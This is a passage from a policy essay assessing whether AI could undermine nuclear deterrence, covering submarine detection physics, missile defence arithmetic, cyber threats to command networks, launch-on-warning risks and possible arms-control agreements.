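But variation in the sea can easily outweigh a gain of that size. Stefanick cites measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan in which the transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 dB with a small change of direction. He also cites Chinese naval researchers who estimated that, near the Miyako Strait, an American towed array, a line of microphones pulled behind a ship, would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has been raising the noise by about 10 dB a decade, enough to cut a sonar's range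 to a third under spherical spreading. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI mainly affects the detection threshold, and perhaps array gain a little. It cannot make the submarine louder or the sea quieter. False alarms are as big a problem here as in the hunt for launchers, because a sonar search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour. Stefanick adds that when false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power.

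### Will the oceans become transparent?

Some analysts expect new technology to overcome these limits. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar made the skies transparent. Stupples expects AI to merge data from many kinds of sensor, operate continuously and learn to predict where submarines will go. China is building a network that would supply such data by linking satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders and seabed sensors to a data centre.

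In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the technologies behind forecasts like this one. He found that only one of them, AI applied to passive sonar, improves detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

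A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which quantum sensors can measure very precisely. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would have only slightly more than twice the range. Existing sensors can detect a submarine at about a kilometre. Some people claim 6 kilometres for quantum sensors, which by the same rule would require about 216 times the sensitivity. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural magnetic noise and is easier to fool with a decoy.

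Satellites cover so much ocean that they would be far more useful if they could detect submerged submarines. A submerged submarine leaves a wake, which can reach the surface and change how the water reflects synthetic aperture radar. American and Soviet scientists studied this effect intensively from the 1970s. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect a wake under the right conditions, but the chance drops sharply when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both.

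A satellite could also shine a laser into the sea and look for light reflected from the hull. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7,000 metres per second would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three of them. At one joule per pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser (laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts). The laser would cover only a narrow line beneath the satellite, and searching a useful width would take much more power. Clouds also block the laser, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, an earlier summary of his study (SSBNs are ballistic missile submarines), Sanchez concludes that satellite detection would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

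He is equally doubtful about advanced acoustic sensors, because they do not address what currently limits detection. As the sonar equation helps to explain, if background noise already drowns out the submarine, a more sensitive microphone will just record more of both. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, does not need the submarine to make any noise. However, the submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it has time to leave.

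In passive sonar, neural networks can outperform older software at classifying underwater sounds when they have enough training data. Stefanick finds that they work best in combination with ocean physics and conventional signal processing, and that they still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they perform across seasons and locations. Navies evidently think the gain is worth paying for. The US Navy tried AI-powered sonar against submarines at a Pacific exercise in 2026 (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Britain is spending £90 million on uncrewed systems, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines (Schuler 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*).

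Like Sanchez, Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) says that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent, but it qualifies this with "for now".

### The Chinese claim of a 5 per cent chance of escape

A Chinese study from August 2025 seems to point the other way. A team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published it in *Electronics Optics & Control*, and Chen describes it in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The team's AI system combines measurements of the water's temperature and salt content with data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters. It then directs the hunt as the submarine tries to get away. In simulations, the system located the submarine about 95 per cent of the time, even though the submarine could zigzag and release decoys or drones, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI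 threaten Western submarines?* (2025).

Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, replied in *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025) that the simulation relied on several layers of linked sensors already being in place. It would presumably also need a lot of data on how the target sounds. They see the simulation as support for the idea of such a network, which would work mainly in waters China controls or in narrow straits. Nobody has shown that China has built and tested all the parts.

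The reply is convincing for missile submarines in the open ocean. Helicopters dropping buoys can search a small area quickly once their crews know roughly where to look, but an attacker hunting American missile submarines would start with tens of millions of square kilometres to search. If the system does work near China, the submarines most at risk are American attack submarines that enter those waters, including any sent to hunt Chinese missile submarines. The system could therefore make China's second strike more secure.

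Stefanick argues that this holds for most new undersea technology. Sensors are easier to install, power and repair close to home, and AI has more data to learn from when its microphones stay in one place and its owner knows which ships have passed. The defender can also use decoys. Russia is developing Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. A simple decoy can play a recording of a submarine, and generative AI could make the imitation more convincing.

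### Following submarines from port

An attacker could avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. American crews did this to Soviet submarines, but crewed attack submarines are scarce and expensive. Uncrewed vehicles could be much more numerous. Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* considers it inevitable that such vehicles will be able to track American missile submarines. It points out that a submarine would struggle to hear a small, slow vehicle, and would reveal its position if it used active sonar to look for one.

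Better AI would help an uncrewed underwater vehicle steer around fishing nets and reefs and decide what to do when it loses contact, but fuel would still limit how long it could stay at sea. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large uncrewed vehicle running on hydrogen and oxygen, which could travel 560 kilometres at 19 km/h or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h. It would run out of fuel after roughly 30 hours at the higher speed or 12 days at the lower one, whereas a nuclear submarine can stay at sea for months. A diesel engine would let the vehicle run longer but make more noise. A quiet nuclear reactor would make it almost as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

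Several vehicles could take turns following the submarine, but nobody would know in advance where it was going, so replacements would have to be spread across the whole area. If each vehicle could call its replacement from 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 vehicles. Stefanick thinks even that range is generous, since the submarine might hear a call loud enough to carry so far. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings as saying that "basic problems of physics" limit communication with underwater vehicles. If the vehicles could communicate secretly over 100 kilometres, however, about 1,000 would be enough.

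A submarine's owner can also check for followers by searching the water just behind the submarine or having it pass over seabed sensors that will detect anything trailing it. Escorts can use active sonar freely because they don't need to hide. These measures make it hard to trail a submarine from port secretly for long, though a country with one submarine on patrol has more reason to worry than a country with ten. Narrow waters are also more dangerous for submarines. Horowitz (2026) warned in testimony to a US congressional commission that Chinese uncrewed vehicles could become a growing challenge to the US Navy in places like the Taiwan Strait.

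### If AI speeds up the research

All of this assumes that sensors improve at about their usual pace. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI (2026) consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing research advance ten times as fast. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a hundred years of progress, reaching a level otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to serve into the 2080s. In this scenario, before the twelfth submarine had made its first deployment, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's life.

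Pruet and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Even so, it exposes a weakness in Sanchez's forecast. He judged AI by what it had done in unclassified sonar research, which is weak evidence of what AI might invent in 2038. Classified work may also be ahead of published work.

But a hundred years of progress may not bring a proportionate improvement in sonar. If sound spreads spherically, extending a sonar's range from 1 kilometre to 100 requires a 40 dB (ten-thousandfold) improvement in picking out the signal. Software can provide some of that by listening for longer or combining more microphones, but the sea constantly distorts the sound, which limits how much either can help. Better processing alone is therefore unlikely to overturn Sanchez's conclusion.

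Huge numbers of cheap sensors might be able to find submarines at sea. A sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching 10 million square kilometres would take at least 32,000 sensors, or 3.2 million if their range were 1 kilometre. All of them would need power and a way to transmit their data. Building such a network is as much an industrial problem as a scientific one, and AI could make it easier by lowering manufacturing costs. A quiet, compact power source could also let uncrewed vehicles follow a submarine for months. The most dangerous discovery would be a trace that even slow, deep submarines cannot avoid leaving and that sensors can detect from far away without constant false alarms, because it would expose every submarine at once.

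AI would also help submarines hide, but perhaps not as quickly as it would help find them. Engineers can update sonar software in weeks, while much of a submarine's quietness depends on machinery and a hull that must last for decades. Stefanick also expects further quieting to bring only small benefits. But navies can add decoys, jammers and escorts more quickly. They would probably also have some warning, because an attacker could hardly fill an ocean with sensors unnoticed.

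Sanchez makes a strong case that none of the methods he examined will expose missile submarines in the open ocean in the next several years. His forecast for the coming decades is much less certain, because it depends on how much AI speeds up the invention and production of new sensors.

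## Command networks, missile defence and the effects of doubt

Even an undetectable submarine cannot retaliate if its crew never receives an order to fire. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a government uses to recognise an attack and order a launch. An attacker who could disable this system would not need to find the weapons. Missile defence would also make it unnecessary to find every weapon if it could shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike.

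### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed both possibilities in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. AI does not change that, so Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to affect the network through cyber attacks.

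To prevent retaliation, a cyber attack would have to close every channel that could carry a launch order at about the same time, and keep them all closed. If there are six channels and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance against each, its chance of closing all six is about 74 per cent. A flaw common to all six would make the attack much easier, so states use different frequencies and different software, and keep some equipment that isn't digital at all. They also isolate important computers from the internet. Isolation helps, but the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility succeeded against isolated computers.

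Orders given in advance are harder to disrupt. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. Cutting a submarine's communications would not stop it from firing, and might help convince its commander that Britain had been destroyed.

How long an attacker must block launch orders depends on the weapon. A missile in a silo may be destroyed if its order arrives half an hour late, but a submarine can wait for weeks. A cyber attack is therefore most useful as part of a larger strike, in which a short delay gives other weapons time to arrive. The attacker would still be relying on malicious software it had never tried on the real network. Winter-Levy points out that testing it there could look like the start of a war, and that a model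 of the network is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of it.

AI's ability to attack software improved sharply in 2026. The AI company Anthropic initially gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws. The evidence was less clear on how much better it was at finding new ones. Organisations using the model reported many more serious flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a program that experts and other AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

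If governments have checked their command networks that carefully, the curl result is more relevant, but outsiders cannot know whether they have. Most of the tests also gave the model a flaw to work on and software it could run, whereas an attacker may have no copy of a command network. The defender can use the same AI to look for flaws in its own network, though repairing a system that must never go offline takes time.

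Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks AI could confuse or delay it, or make its owners trust it less. That is much easier than silencing every channel, and it could be dangerous even if nobody intended a first strike. In the war games described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command. Many did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

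### Shooting down what survives

Suppose 50 warheads survive a first strike and the attacker has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. If the attacker fires two at each warhead, it can engage only 22 of them. The chance that both interceptors miss is 0.45², or about 20 per cent, so about four of the 22 get through. Together with the 28 it could not engage, about 32 warheads reach their targets.

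Stopping every warhead takes far more interceptors. The table shows how many the attacker would need for at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor hits or misses independently.

| Surviving warheads | Hit rate | Interceptors per target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, each with four convincing decoys | 55% | 8 | 2,000 |
| 50, no decoys | 55% | 8 | 400 |
| 50, no decoys | 80% | 4 | 200 |
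| 5, no decoys | 55% | 5 | 25 |

AI could help most by telling warheads from decoys, which here would cut the requirement from 2,000 to 400. But the software would have to learn from observing a rival's missile tests, and Winter-Levy notes that the rival can hide its decoys or deliberately make its tests misleading. If the software misclassifies a new type of decoy once, it will probably do so every time, and the assumption that misses are independent fails.

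The last row shows why missile defence worries states that fear a first strike. Forty-four interceptors would do little against 50 warheads but might well stop five. Better tracking and interception reinforce each other, because each warhead destroyed on the ground is one fewer to shoot down.

### If AI makes interceptors cheap

Missile defence has usually had a bad cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale gives the example of a $10 million interceptor used against a $1 million missile. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork in military projects and cut the cost of those projects by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then build tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old price for missiles.

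His evidence comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is intellectual labour. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on producing and launching rockets, which covers materials and manual work as well as engineering.

These shares don't by themselves support a tenfold saving. If AI made all the research and administration free but left production unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold saving, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale's answer is that many parts are expensive because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, while its physical components may cost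 only a few thousand. This makes a large saving plausible, but a country building tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread its engineering costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. It would cut the price of Pimpale's interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defence may need several interceptors per warhead. His example of a reversed cost ratio uses a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold saving. Most interceptors in low orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 2 per cent are within reach of a launch site, having 400 in range requires 20,000 in orbit.

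Building all this would take years, and the rival would see it happening. It could add missiles and decoys, or use weapons that avoid the defence, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work for a while, but expects the rival to lose the spending race in the end. That would require the AI lead to last throughout construction. If the rival gets similar AI two years later, its missiles become cheaper too. His scenario is possible if one country gains a large and lasting lead, but much less likely if the leading countries stay close together.

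### Why an attacker would hesitate

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. An attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command networks in one operation it could never rehearse, and a defender can often respond with cheap measures such as netting over roads. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would stake the country on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

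Some strategists would object that a first strike need not be perfect. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing view in the American government that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a strike that destroys most of an enemy's weapons has value. This is true for a leader who believes nuclear war is coming anyway, but it gives a leader who expects peace no reason to attack, since losing two cities would still be terrible.

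A bigger difficulty for their argument is that defenders may not have time to respond if AI improves very quickly. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not notice that a country had become much better at analysing the data it already had. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, though he expects governments to be slow to trust and use a sudden breakthrough.

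### Fear without a first strike

Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can frighten the defender even when it restrains the attacker. Suppose new software gives a country a 20 per cent chance of destroying all its rival's weapons. Attacking would be mad, because the country would face an 80 per cent chance of retaliation. But the rival may be unwilling to tolerate a 20 per cent chance of losing its deterrent in an attack. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, noticed a similar asymmetry during the Cold War. He said that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured.

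Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, made this the centre of their analysis for RAND. They drew on three workshops in May and June 2017, which brought 50 participants together to consider how AI might affect nuclear risk by 2040. Most worked on nuclear security, AI or policy. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that tasks such as tracking every launcher would remain too hard, even for advanced AI.
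- "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that a system which barely worked could do so if rivals believed in it.
- "Subversionists" emphasised how easily an opponent can fool AI. This could reassure a country hiding its missiles, but it could also tempt an attacker who believed it could fool a warning system.

At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could make it possible to track retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because it expected the side hiding its forces to deceive the software. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts that Geist later made the same argument, describing AI as a possible "fog of war machine".

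Geist and Lohn concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations might substantially weaken a state's sense of security. A capability that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does, because it creates fear and makes mistakes more likely. They also noted that better monitoring could reassure rivals. If nobody could prepare an attack in secret, governments would have less reason to fear one and might manage with smaller arsenals. However, this would require both sides to have similar monitoring, peaceful intentions and well-founded trust in their systems. If only one side had good monitoring, the other would probably feel more vulnerable.

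The workshops collected expert opinion, so they cannot show how governments will react. China's behaviour is a better test.

### What China fears and what it has built

Chinese military researchers have warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Chris Buckley of The New York Times found these warnings in a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two authors at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

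China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, and it has built some 320 new missile silos. Silos don't depend on hiding, so they make sense for a state that expects its mobile launchers to become easier to find. An attacker that sent two warheads at each new silo would use 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

The timing suggests that AI did not start China's nuclear build-up. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. The earlier force, built mainly against the Soviet Union, had little ability to retaliate against America. Zhang attributes the build-up mainly to fear of American missile defences and of strikes on China's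 nuclear forces. Some American officials see other motives, including parity with the United States and the ability to coerce neighbours.

Zhang's explanation supports the general claim that doubt about whether their weapons would survive an attack leads states to build more, but it gives little support to the claim that AI has already caused such a buildup. The studies Buckley reviewed show what military researchers think, and those researchers may exaggerate a threat to win attention or money. Still, AI adds to a fear that Chinese leaders already had, and it could affect how many more weapons they build and how quickly they plan to fire them.

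### Dangerous ways to feel safer

A larger arsenal is the simplest remedy, but the other side may see it as preparation for a first strike and expand its own. Launch on warning is cheaper, and the US Defense Department says China has begun to build this capability. It would protect the new silos from a surprise attack but make accidental war more likely.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and did not report it as an attack. If a country has five such alarms in 50 years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a mistaken launch, the risk of at least one mistaken launch in that period is about 5 per cent. If shorter decision times raise the chance to 5 per cent per alarm, that risk rises to about 23 per cent.

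AI could lower this risk by detecting real launches sooner and making fewer mistakes. But there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on, and people can trust machines too much. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable automated assistant missed events that it didn't report, and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. An officer judging a missile warning, as Petrov did, might make the same errors.

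The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was designed to automate part of the process of nuclear retaliation. It would look for signs of a nuclear explosion and check whether the leadership was still in contact. If contact had been lost, according to most accounts, the system would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision. Accounts differ on other details of how it worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2019, two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need an AI version.

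Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously. The United States has promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, while Russia, which has weaker conventional forces, has pursued uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may also be tempted to take such risks. If this is right, a country that uses AI to threaten its rival's missiles may push the rival to automate their launch.

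Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the idea properly. Some of the available evidence does not fit the idea well. Britain, France and China have much smaller arsenals than Russia, yet all three have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. These promises may reflect real caution, or they may be easy to make in peacetime.

A state may also automate nuclear launch to frighten others, even if its own weapons are safe. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to respond with missiles or strike aircraft. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, President Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

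Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the human-controlled one. It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Russia from about 11 to 20 per cent. A second study of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

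A sample of 117 members of Parliament thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons under human control (38.5 per cent) and under automation (39.1 per cent), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or found it easier to justify backing down.

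The study probably overstates how useful automation would be, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy without revealing how the system worked. The results still give leaders a reason to automate even if they don't fear for their own missiles, so secure forces alone might not prevent automation.

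### Agreements that could help

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz proposes building on this with an agreement on human involvement in early warning and another, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, on sharing information about accidents involving autonomous military systems. Such measures are fairly easy to accept because neither side has to give up weapons. But they don't give leaders more time to decide, and a leader with 90 seconds to check a computer's warning has little real control.

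Limits on the weapons that cause the fear would do more. Geist and Lohn calculate that destroying a mobile launcher with only one or two warheads would require firing from close by, so they suggest verifiable agreements to keep suitable weapons a certain distance away. Pimpale considers caps on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but sees little reason for the leading country to accept them. That country might have a reason if its rival would otherwise adopt launch on warning, since a mistaken launch would hit the leader's own cities. Inspectors could count interceptors and satellites, but would find it much harder to verify how well a rival's software analyses satellite images.
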